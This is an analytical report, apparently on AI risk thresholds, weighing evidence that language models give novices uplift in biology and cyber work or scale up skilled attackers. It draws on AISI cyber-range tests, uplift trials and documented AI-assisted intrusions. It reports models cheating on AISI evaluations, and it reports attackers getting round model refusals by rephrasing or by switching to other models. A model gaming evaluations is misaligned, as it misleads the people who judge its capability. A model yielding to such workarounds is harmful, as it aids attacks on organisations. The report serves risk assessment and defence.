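Models have a much larger effect on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems, including virology questions and practical programming tasks. Some problems allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had results from experts working without models, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

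The study was small and less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. One cohort had 10 people without scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. The other had 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, each of whom worked under only one condition. Some participants had experience testing language models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, these weaknesses alone would not easily explain an effect of this size.

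The two studies measured different things, so their results can both be right. A computer task ends with an answer, which the model can supply. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so in many cases participants would have done best to copy the model's answer. In a laboratory task, the participant has to produce living cells or a working sample, which means carrying out the model's answer by hand, noticing when something has gone wrong and keeping going through every later step. Using one wrong material can ruin a month of this work, while getting one answer out of ten wrong on a test lowers the score by only a tenth.

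How much this matters for a threshold depends on what the developer means by enabling a novice. Mid-2025 models already provided a great deal of uplift if expert advice on the difficult steps is enough, but the laboratory trial offers no clear evidence that they helped novices complete the work. Written tests measure the advice, and the gap between the studies suggests that developers who rely on them could considerably overestimate how much a model helps novices finish.

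Companies could still be right to act on such tests. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own trials, Claude models gave notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's stricter protection of Claude Opus 4. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. A company that waits for a large laboratory trial will get its results months after the model goes on sale, as happened with the trial by Hong and colleagues, which ended its laboratory work in August 2025 and was published in February 2026.

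In the computer study, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. These self-reports do not show that participants obtained enough to do harm.

### Thin evidence on novice hackers

Human studies provide much less evidence about cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes how AI assistance affected a beginner's entry into capture-the-flag contests over time. It reports that the assistance gave the learner a structure to follow and seems to have helped them grasp strategy faster. But the study compares the learner with people who had entered a national contest, not with similar beginners who lacked the AI, so it cannot separate the AI's effect from that of ordinary practice or talent.

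In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of cyber defence, participants got significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. They improved most on this task, where they had less direct experience of the data. This supports the general idea that models narrow gaps in expertise, including for defenders. A developer cannot infer from this result whether a beginner with a model could break into a company.

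Neither study replaces a randomised trial in which novices and experienced hackers attack realistic targets with a current model. However, such a trial might now be less informative about novices than it once was, because if a model can finish an attack by itself, a beginner may need little more than access to the model and the ability to start it.

### Models alone in a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has done the most detailed public work on whether models can do this. One of its cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company. It has about 20 machines in four connected networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI's specialists built in flaws that let an attacker go from first exploring the network to taking it over in 32 steps.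 They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The model works without human direction and can read and write up to 100 million tokens, which are short pieces of text. AISI counts the steps the model completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how researchers group the steps into nine milestones for some purposes, so that a run that stops halfway still provides information.

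In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at industrial attacks.

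By May, a newer version of the same model had completed both ranges. The table gives the completion rates AISI has reported since April, including those for "Zero Energy", a harder range described below.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
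| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do a task, but not how reliably. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with 26% to 88%. The apparent doubling between April and May could therefore be chance, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that GPT-5.5's results show the gains were not limited to one model family.

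The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI found that models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a run may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

The Last Ones is an easy target. It had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools found in many real networks, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The exercise also began after the attacker had gained initial access. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended companies, but concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended ones once it was inside their networks.

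The Decoder reported that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released about seven months earlier. Because AISI had few ranges, it treated this gap as weaker evidence than the gap of about four months on its shorter tests.

### How fast the length of manageable tasks has grown

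AISI also uses a larger set of short, self-contained tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert that long.

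In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

Some of the evidence for the faster trend is solid. When AISI left out any single model released before Mythos Preview, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar estimate of 4.2 months from results by METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons for software engineering.

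The exact horizons of the latest models are much less certain. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest was estimated at 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not show where it would begin to fail. AISI timed human experts on over a third of all the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

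AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get credit for a skill it has not used, so testers need to read the records of successful runs before they trust the scores.

A time horizon measures difficulty, not output, so a longer one does not by itself mean that an attacker could complete more operations.

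### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI built Zero Energy partly to test whether models could overcome stronger security. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted attack route.

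AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both models had succeeded in every completed run. An unrelated technical fault cut short one attempt by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, so this is strong evidence of consistency under the test conditions.

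GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, a hardened network, even though it had the best result in July on The Last Ones, which is weakly defended. A model that nearly masters a weakly defended network may therefore be unable to defeat a hardened one. Inferring safety from failure looks just as risky, since OpenAI's models went from no successes to complete success in one generation.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range's machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. One standard set of Windows protections was switched off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most organisations now depend on. A set-up error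 gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without help. Both judgements seem reasonable. Many organisations have no one monitoring their networks overnight, so the lack of a security team makes the test more realistic for them.

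Some evidence suggests that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. If this pattern holds on real networks, test ranges without defenders leave out the part of an attack that models are worst at, so their results overstate how dangerous the models are to organisations with good security teams.

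### Why neither kind of test measures scale

Uplift trials cannot show how many operations a model lets attackers run. The main result of the laboratory trial was whether each participant completed the central sequence, so it would have been the same if the models had let successful participants complete it five times. The participants were also novices, while the case for monitoring scale is mostly about people who are already skilled.

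A cyber range comes closer, because a model that completes it needs no human labour for the stages the range covers. But AISI tests one target at a time and does not count the work left to a human operator, who still has to choose the victim, gain initial access in most of these tests, and turn the result into money or damage. As the speed-up formula showed, these remaining hours can limit the whole operation. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

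The most useful figures for scale are therefore about cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. With $10,000, an attacker who could use these models without safeguards could pay for about 23 median runs of GPT-6 Astra or 59 of GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models succeeded every time, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have missed this large gain in attempts per dollar.

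A direct measure of scale would be the number of completed operations per operator-hour or per dollar. Its cost version is:

**cost per completed operation = (operator hours per attempt × hourly pay + computing cost per attempt) / chance of success**

Suppose a skilled team spends 40 hours on each attempt, is paid $100 an hour and succeeds half the time. With a model, an operator spends two hours on each attempt, and computing costs $168. The $168 comes from the median run above, and the other figures are invented.

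| Method | Chance of success | Operator hours per completed operation | Cost per completed operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without a model | 50% | 80 | $8,000 |
| Model, no active defenders | 100% | 2 | $368 |
| Model, good defenders | 10% | 20 | $3,680 |
| Model, excellent defenders | 2% | 100 | $18,400 |

Against networks like AISI's, the model would let the same operators complete 40 times as many attacks. If defenders stopped nine out of ten attempts, the operators would still complete four times as many, at less than half the cost. The model would cost more per success than the human team only if its success rate fell below about 5%. Active defenders could therefore reduce the fortyfold increase to a small one or none, but their presence alone doesn't guarantee that automation is harmless. A developer who knows the success rate only on undefended ranges cannot tell which of these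 rows applies to real attacks.

The table favors the model in one respect, because it counts only the time and computing used in a failed attempt and leaves out the warning that a failure can give defenders. But it also favors the human team, since good defenders would stop some of that team's attacks too.

Researchers have begun adding active defenders to these tests. One experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set an AI attacker against an AI defender on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, but the defender had full documentation and administrator access, while the attacker started from outside with little information. The researchers measured success by the number of machines the attacker fully controlled. Such a test could provide the success rate for the formula if the defender is about as good as those an attacker would really meet. AISI also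 plans to add active defences to its ranges.

The tests would then lack only human participants. Researchers could add novices to the test of experienced operators proposed earlier and randomly assign everyone to work with or without a model. The number of operations each group completed would measure, in the same unit, how much the model helped novices and how much it multiplied experts' output. Novices without a model might complete no operations, but researchers would no longer have to infer scale from a model's performance on a single network.

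## What recorded attacks show about who gains and how

Unlike the controlled tests, recorded attacks involve real victims and operators who meant to harm them. But nobody can rerun an attack without the model, so investigators have to judge what the operator could have done alone, usually from the prompts, notes and mistakes left behind.

The best-documented cases fit operational scaling more often than novice uplift. Most operators already had some skill and used models to reach more victims or work faster. A few beginners broke into companies, but no published case shows a beginner defeating a hardened target.

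### The first cases, in 2025

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a "sophisticated" criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and extort the owners. The attacks hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what might otherwise have needed a team. This is operational scaling, because the criminal was already capable and the model replaced extra labour.

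Anthropic also reported that month that criminals with few technical skills were using AI to develop ransomware, a task that would previously have required years of training. One of them sold the ransomware to others. The seller's case fits novice uplift, but its effect on the number of attacks is uncertain. Beginners could already rent ransomware, so the buyers may only have gained one more supplier.

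Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* followed in November. The company suspected a state had sponsored the operation, which it calls GTG-1002. It found that the attackers could use Claude to carry out 80–90% of tactical operations independently. If this had freed the same share of the attackers' time, the speed-up formula would limit their output to five to ten times its previous level. But Anthropic counted operations, not hours, and the decisions left to people may have taken longer than the commands the model ran. The case fits scaling, but we can't tell from the percentage how much more the attackers achieved.

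Investigators have no agreed way to measure a model's share of the work in an attack. Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case. In the November report, Anthropic wrote of its earlier "vibe hacking" findings that humans had remained "very much in the loop". These descriptions could both be accurate if the model performed every stage while a person steered it, but read separately, they suggest very different levels of autonomy.

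### Ten cases from 2026

The table classifies ten later cases by one rule. A case fits novice uplift if investigators had evidence that the operator lacked the necessary skill before using a model. It fits scaling if the people involved reached more targets or worked faster than so few people normally would.

Five of the cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The firewall campaign comes from AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an investigation by Amazon's security staff. Two Help Net Security articles, *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) and *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026), describe one case each, based on work by the security firms OALABS and Gambit Security. The last two cases come from NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents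 To Breach Over 100 Companies* (a syndicated Reuters story) and Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*.

| Case | Operator's earlier skill, and the evidence for it | Model's share of the work | Targets and result | Victims' defences | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall campaign | Low to medium: notes and tools on an exposed server | Plans, tools and commands | Over 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries | Weak | Both |
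| OALABS attacker | Low: prompts from over 1,000 sessions | Nearly all | At least 14 companies breached | Not known | Novice uplift |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Not established | Large part of every stage | 42 targets, at least 14 entered | Not known | Scaling |
| Russian espionage group | High: methods and targets match a state group | Most routine work | Over 20 organisations targeted, mail taken from at least eight | Not known | Scaling |
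| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Experienced: earlier thefts by the same collective | Nearly all in one operation | One breach exposed about 200 further organisations | Not known | Scaling |
| Chinese-speaking group with student members | Trained: studies and work history | Continuous research and scanning | About 50 organisations targeted, at least three entered | Not known | Scaling |
| Criminal who turned to AI companies | Experienced: earlier intrusions | Parallel attacks, directed by a person | About 30 companies attacked in four days | Mixed | Scaling |
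| Suspected ransomware operator | Not established | Commands, scripts and ranking of data | Six organisations entered | Not known | Unclear |
| Chinese-speaking website attacker | Not established | Nearly all | Over 1,200 sites tried, over 100 entered | Not known | Scaling |
| Operator with 12 agents | Probably high: the attack system they built | Scanning, coding and attacks | Hundreds of targets in 11 countries, some breached | Not known | Scaling |

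The three cases from 2025 bring the total to 13. Nine fit scaling alone, two fit novice uplift alone, one fits both and one is unclear. Nobody has established how skilled three of the operators were. If all three were beginners, the number of cases involving novice uplift would rise from three to six, and ten cases would still involve scaling.

OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, but published accounts give a fairly clear picture of the victims' defenses in only two of the ten cases. A long list of victims is therefore poor evidence of whether that part of the threshold was met.

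The operator with 12 agents also shows how hard it has become to judge an attacker's skill. Researchers at Acronis, the security company that found the operation, were impressed by the operator's system. But commercial AI models had helped build it, so its quality could partly reflect the models' ability. Anthropic similarly says that in its own investigations, the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of the attacker's skill.

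### What low-skilled operators achieved

The firewall campaign is the best evidence that a weak operator can reach many victims. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that control traffic in and out of an organisation's network. At several organisations, the intruder also stole complete databases of login details. The company's analysts believe that an attack on this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

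That judgement is more convincing for the later stages than for the first. The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login check, and automated password guessing is much older than language models. A beginner with an ordinary downloaded tool might have got into some of them. Such tools are less likely to have matched the models' help with planning and toolmaking inside the networks. The figure of 600 overstates the number of victims, since some organisations owned several of the firewalls.

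The operator mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. According to AWS, the models produced accurate instructions, but the operator could not adapt when a network differed from the plan. The operator described one victim's key systems as "well-protected" in their notes, and moved to easier targets when they met stronger defences. The models did far more to increase how many organisations the operator could attack than how difficult those attacks could be.

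The attacker studied by OALABS gives the clearest view of a beginner at work. The researchers recovered complete logs because he had run his AI agents on someone else's server, whose owner found them. He typed short, vague instructions, and Claude worked out which weaknesses to look for, wrote the code and collected the data, with OpenAI's Codex doing a smaller part of the work. The logs record breaches of at least 14 companies.

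Vague prompts alone are weak evidence of low skill, because an expert in a hurry might also write them. Careless security is weak evidence too. The attacker asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name, but one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also exposed parts of his own infrastructure. OALABS' judgement is stronger because it rests on more than 1,000 sessions, in which the agent repeatedly supplied steps the attacker did not seem to know.

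The models helped him achieve a skilled attacker's result if the measure is a completed break-in, but the logs don't show whether he made any money from the crime. Claude and Codex refused most often when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, though he eventually got a list of suggestions.

None of these cases shows a low-skilled actor defeating a hardened target. The firewall operator tried and failed, and the published account of the OALABS case does not describe the 14 companies' defences. The ransomware seller supplied a tool, so his case does not show which targets the tool could defeat.

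Two other cases could be exceptions. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common system for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites, and patching would not have protected them because no patch existed. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI raising "low-level" hacktivists to the standard of advanced groups, but does not say what this person could do before using Claude. It is also unclear whether anyone was monitoring the sites.

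The website attacker may be closer to the missing example of a beginner breaching a well-defended company. The attacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and the agents did almost everything else. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they located a related system and broke into it after hours of trial and error. Snorre Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who watched the campaign, said that this was not beginners' work. NDTV's report does not establish whether the attacker was a beginner or whether the company was well defended.

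The lack of a confirmed example is also less reassuring now than it was early in the year. The firewall campaign ended about two months before any model completed AISI's simulated company network. None of the cyber operations Anthropic described used its more capable Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. A beginner using the strongest model without safeguards might do considerably better than anyone in the table.

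### What skilled operators gained

Anthropic writes that shortages of working exploits and of skilled people to use them have historically limited cyber operations. OpenAI's High threshold concerns bottlenecks of this kind. In several of the cases, models appear to have eased both shortages.

The Chinese-speaking group with student members had models search for flaws around the clock, including while the operators were away. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Some of these may not be real, since models can report flaws that do not exist, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own laboratory. One member had worked as an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations, so the group was not made up of novices.

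The Russian espionage group used models to save a different kind of labour. Security companies slow attackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces them to rewrite it. This group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to the state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The company argues that AI has shifted the burden of adapting back onto defenders, and that attackers could, "at least in theory", now adapt faster than defenders can respond. That caution seems right, because the report does not give the time either side took.

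Speed is easier to see among the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, members of a loose criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one case, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The operators often did not understand the networks they had entered, and they left the details to the model. Even experienced criminals can therefore be novices in a particular system, which makes novice uplift harder to separate from operational scaling.

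The website attacker's case gives a rare estimate of what an automated break-in costs. Fagerland put the whole campaign at roughly $5,000 in computing, or about $50 per success. Roughly eleven in twelve attempts had not succeeded, so the cost per site tried was only about $4. A successful intrusion typically took the agents 23 hours, so the 100 successes represent about 2,300 hours of machine work in only a few weeks, more than a full-time employee works in a year.

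Using the formula from the previous section, suppose the operator spent 40 hours on the whole campaign and valued that time at $100 an hour. Labour would add $40 to the cost of each break-in, for a total of $90. Even if the operator had spent ten times as long, the total would be $450, still far below the invented $8,000 for a human team. However, these are costs per break-in, not per profitable crime. Reuters could not determine how much data the attacker took. Deere, a farm equipment maker, said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja, a home appliance maker, said the affected site held only product support information.

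Other recorded attacks also had low success rates. The operator with 12 agents identified targets at 45 Thai universities and took data from three, or about 7%, close to the website attacker's 8%. The hacktivist did better, entering at least 14 of 42 targets. These rates are well below the newest models' perfect scores on AISI's hardest range. The comparison is rough, because the attackers used other models and each investigator counted successes differently.

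The criminal who turned to attacking AI companies shows how scale can fail to overcome a strong defence. He was experienced and had plenty of automation. After one method worked, he repeated it with small changes against about 30 companies in four days, mainly hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen separate approaches to that model, and all of them failed.

Smaller reports describe the same pattern of high volume. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation that used Claude Code to help carry out more than 900 successful exploits. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal whose agents obtained thousands of login details in less than six hours. NDTV reports that Gambit Security documented a third case in September, in which attackers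 breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

More automated attacks did not always do more damage. Anthropic writes that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", and that several of its most serious cases involved a person directing every step. This supports the earlier objection to thresholds that focus on full automation. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money.

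Models' mistakes can cause unintended harm. In one intrusion by the suspected ransomware operator, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings at an Australian energy utility, and the firewall became unreachable. Help Net Security also reports that Claude left revealing descriptions of its activity in victims' systems. Such errors could help defenders by exposing an attack early. At a utility or a hospital, however, an accidental outage could do more damage than the theft the attacker had planned.

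### Experts who saved time in biology and weapons work

None of the recorded biology cases involves a successful novice. Anthropic describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Everyone involved was a working scientist, and their projects concerned dangerous viruses, venoms and toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and treats the cases as evidence of research with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

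The benefits ranged from small to considerable. One researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks to plan experiments on bird flu, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. Another researcher had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. This counts as productivity-only uplift if the researcher could have written the same proposal alone. The company also searched 30 days of activity connected to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

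The recorded cases do not rule out that novices gain from AI in biology. Anthropic designed its biological safeguards to stop novices from making known weapons, so they may have been blocked. Or very few people may have tried. A beginner who asks openly for a weapon is easier to stop than a scientist whose request looks like medicine. In two of the five cases, the scientists worked largely without interruption because the safeguards were not meant to cover novel compounds. The record shows that experts want this help and can sometimes get it, but it cannot be used to compare the risk from experts with the risk from novices.

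The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group, which already had weapons hardware and experience with it, test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. This case does not fit neatly under either criterion, because the members were experts in one part of the project and needed help with another. A developer that sorts users into novices and experts could overlook teams that lack just one skill.

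### What larger collections of cases add

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that 560 of them, or 67%, used Claude for preparatory work such as writing malware, while only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had entered.

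Low-skilled users in the sample used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI can perform technical tasks for people who lack the knowledge. The narrow gap is consistent with novice uplift, but the study does not show how many techniques each group would have used without Claude. A list of techniques also does not show which ones worked; the firewall operator, for example, tried many things and failed at most of the difficult ones.

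The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding dangerous ones. Anthropic extracted the techniques from summaries of each account's activity. It included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so an account that asked one harmful question and then stopped would probably not qualify.

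A public database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), covers more companies. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, started it in 2026 to track attacks in which criminals used AI or credibly seem to have done so. It grades the evidence for each attack and records how much of the work AI did. Miessler's *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) also describes a second site that tracks 154 open-source tools for attacking with AI.

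| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the cases recorded in 2024, including several in which known hacking groups used ChatGPT, AI only assisted human attackers. By 2026, it was carrying out at least part of the attack in almost half of recorded cases. The number of recorded cases also rose, but this may mostly reflect greater interest from investigators and journalists. That interest does not as easily explain the growing share of attacks carried out partly by AI, though autonomous attacks make better stories and may be more likely to be published.

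These entries vary in reliability. The database lists 146 of its 289 attacks as confirmed, which requires both supporting evidence and a statement from someone in a position to know, such as the victim or the AI provider. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers, and most of the others rely on one company's account.

Google has also reported a move towards autonomy. *Google avertizează*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Monitorul de Galati, summarises the latest report from Google's threat intelligence group. The group found that Russian hackers had used specialised agents to attack French media, entertainment and education websites. The agents found flaws and developed ways to exploit them without human guidance. Google considered the techniques largely familiar but warned that attackers could now do in hours or days what once took a team months.

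ReliaQuest, a security company, similarly concluded from the incidents it reviewed that AI has made attacks cheaper and easier to scale without fundamentally changing how intruders work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, also says that attackers still rely on old, easy methods but use AI to move faster once they are inside. He told NDTV, for its article *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, that AI is not yet a better hacker than the best human.

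This agreement is good evidence that scaling is the usual effect, since the companies see different attacks and sell different products, but it does not rule out new capabilities. Anthropic writes that none of its cases depended on an "entirely novel technique", yet two of them involved previously undocumented flaws. The company may mean that finding a new flaw is itself a familiar kind of attack. By contrast, OpenAI can count new exploits towards its Critical level if they work against enough hardened systems.

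### Whether there are more attacks overall

If models remove limits on attackers' output, the number of attacks should eventually rise, or attackers should exploit flaws sooner. The available totals give some support to this. TechRadar's *Hackers are harnessing AI to exploit security flaws faster than ever* reports that IBM's security researchers found a 44% rise in attacks on internet-facing applications in a year. Exploited software flaws accounted for 40% of the incidents they observed in 2025.

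IBM's ransomware figures fit novice uplift better than operational scaling. Active groups increased by almost 50%, while publicly disclosed attacks increased by 12%. If both counts are accurate, the average group carried out about a quarter fewer disclosed attacks than the year before. Scaling by existing gangs should have raised that average, whereas an influx of small new gangs would lower it. IBM says that AI mainly lowers the barrier to entry.

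However, gangs sometimes split up or change their names, which increases the number of groups without adding any criminals. Disclosed attacks exclude victims who quietly pay. A group that used AI to choose richer victims could also attack fewer of them and earn more. A 12% increase in disclosed attacks is therefore weak evidence about either criterion.

Separating AI's effect from other causes is harder still. Companies put more software online each year, and researchers find more flaws in it. Better monitoring can also increase the number of attacks investigators detect, even if the real number stays the same. A victim may know that someone stole a database but not whether a model wrote the commands. Police figures based on victims' reports have the same weakness.

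IBM's latest figures cover 2025, when *AI Hacking Incidents* recorded only 13 attacks in which AI did some of the attack work. Most of the autonomous campaigns described above took place in 2026, so any effect on the total should appear in reports published in 2027.

A better test would compare attacks that models can easily automate, such as break-ins through software flaws, with attacks that still depend on people, such as bribing an employee. If the first kind grew much faster soon after more capable models became available, and investigators detected both kinds equally well, AI would be a more likely cause. Researchers could also measure the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use by criminals. Both methods would need consistent records over several years, and neither would show whether the additional attackers were novices.

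### Which attackers the record leaves out

AI companies can see what people do with their own models, but not what they do elsewhere. The operator with 12 agents moved offensive work to weaker models on rented hardware after commercial ones refused to help. One platform for biologists automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Any single provider may therefore see only part of an operation, and could overestimate or underestimate the total help an attacker received.

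Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. A developer therefore cannot use these cases to estimate what share of all attackers are novices. The nine-to-two majority for scaling alone could partly reflect a preference for state espionage and large criminal campaigns, since providers would seldom publish a case study about a beginner who disrupted one company.

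Independent investigators have the opposite bias. Researchers learned of the firewall campaign, the OALABS attacker, the website attacker and the operator with 12 agents because the attackers had left files or systems exposed, or had put them on a machine someone else controlled. Careful attackers are much less likely to appear in this part of the record. If carelessness goes with inexperience, beginners will be overrepresented, and the most capable users of AI may not have been caught at all.

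## Whether faster work alone should trigger safeguards

Many of the attackers described above already knew how to break into systems, and models mainly let them do more of it. This is close to productivity-only uplift, and a developer has to decide whether a model that gives attackers only this kind of uplift needs extra safeguards.

One position is that faster work alone should never trigger safeguards, because almost every useful model makes people faster. Another is that it should, because enough extra attacks can do as much damage as a new kind of attack. A compromise is to require safeguards only when the speedup is large, when the model takes over the last work a person had to do, or when defenders cannot keep up.

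### Why a developer might ignore speed

Email made fraud faster and cheaper, but few people think email providers should have served only vetted customers. As with biology, a threshold that nearly every useful model crosses would also be a poor indicator of danger.

Defenders also benefit from faster work. OpenAI describes them as "often outnumbered and under-resourced", so an hour saved may be worth more to them than to an attacker. Its Aardvark agent searches software for flaws and proposes fixes, and OpenAI planned to offer it free to some non-commercial open-source projects. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

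Restrictions can therefore backfire. In the invented example below, a model lets attackers make five times as many attempts but helps defenders stop half of the attacks that used to succeed. If the developer restricts the model for everyone, attackers switch to tools that are almost as good, while most defenders lose its help.

| Policy | Attackers' attempts | Chance of success, compared with before | Successful attacks |
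|---|---|---|---|
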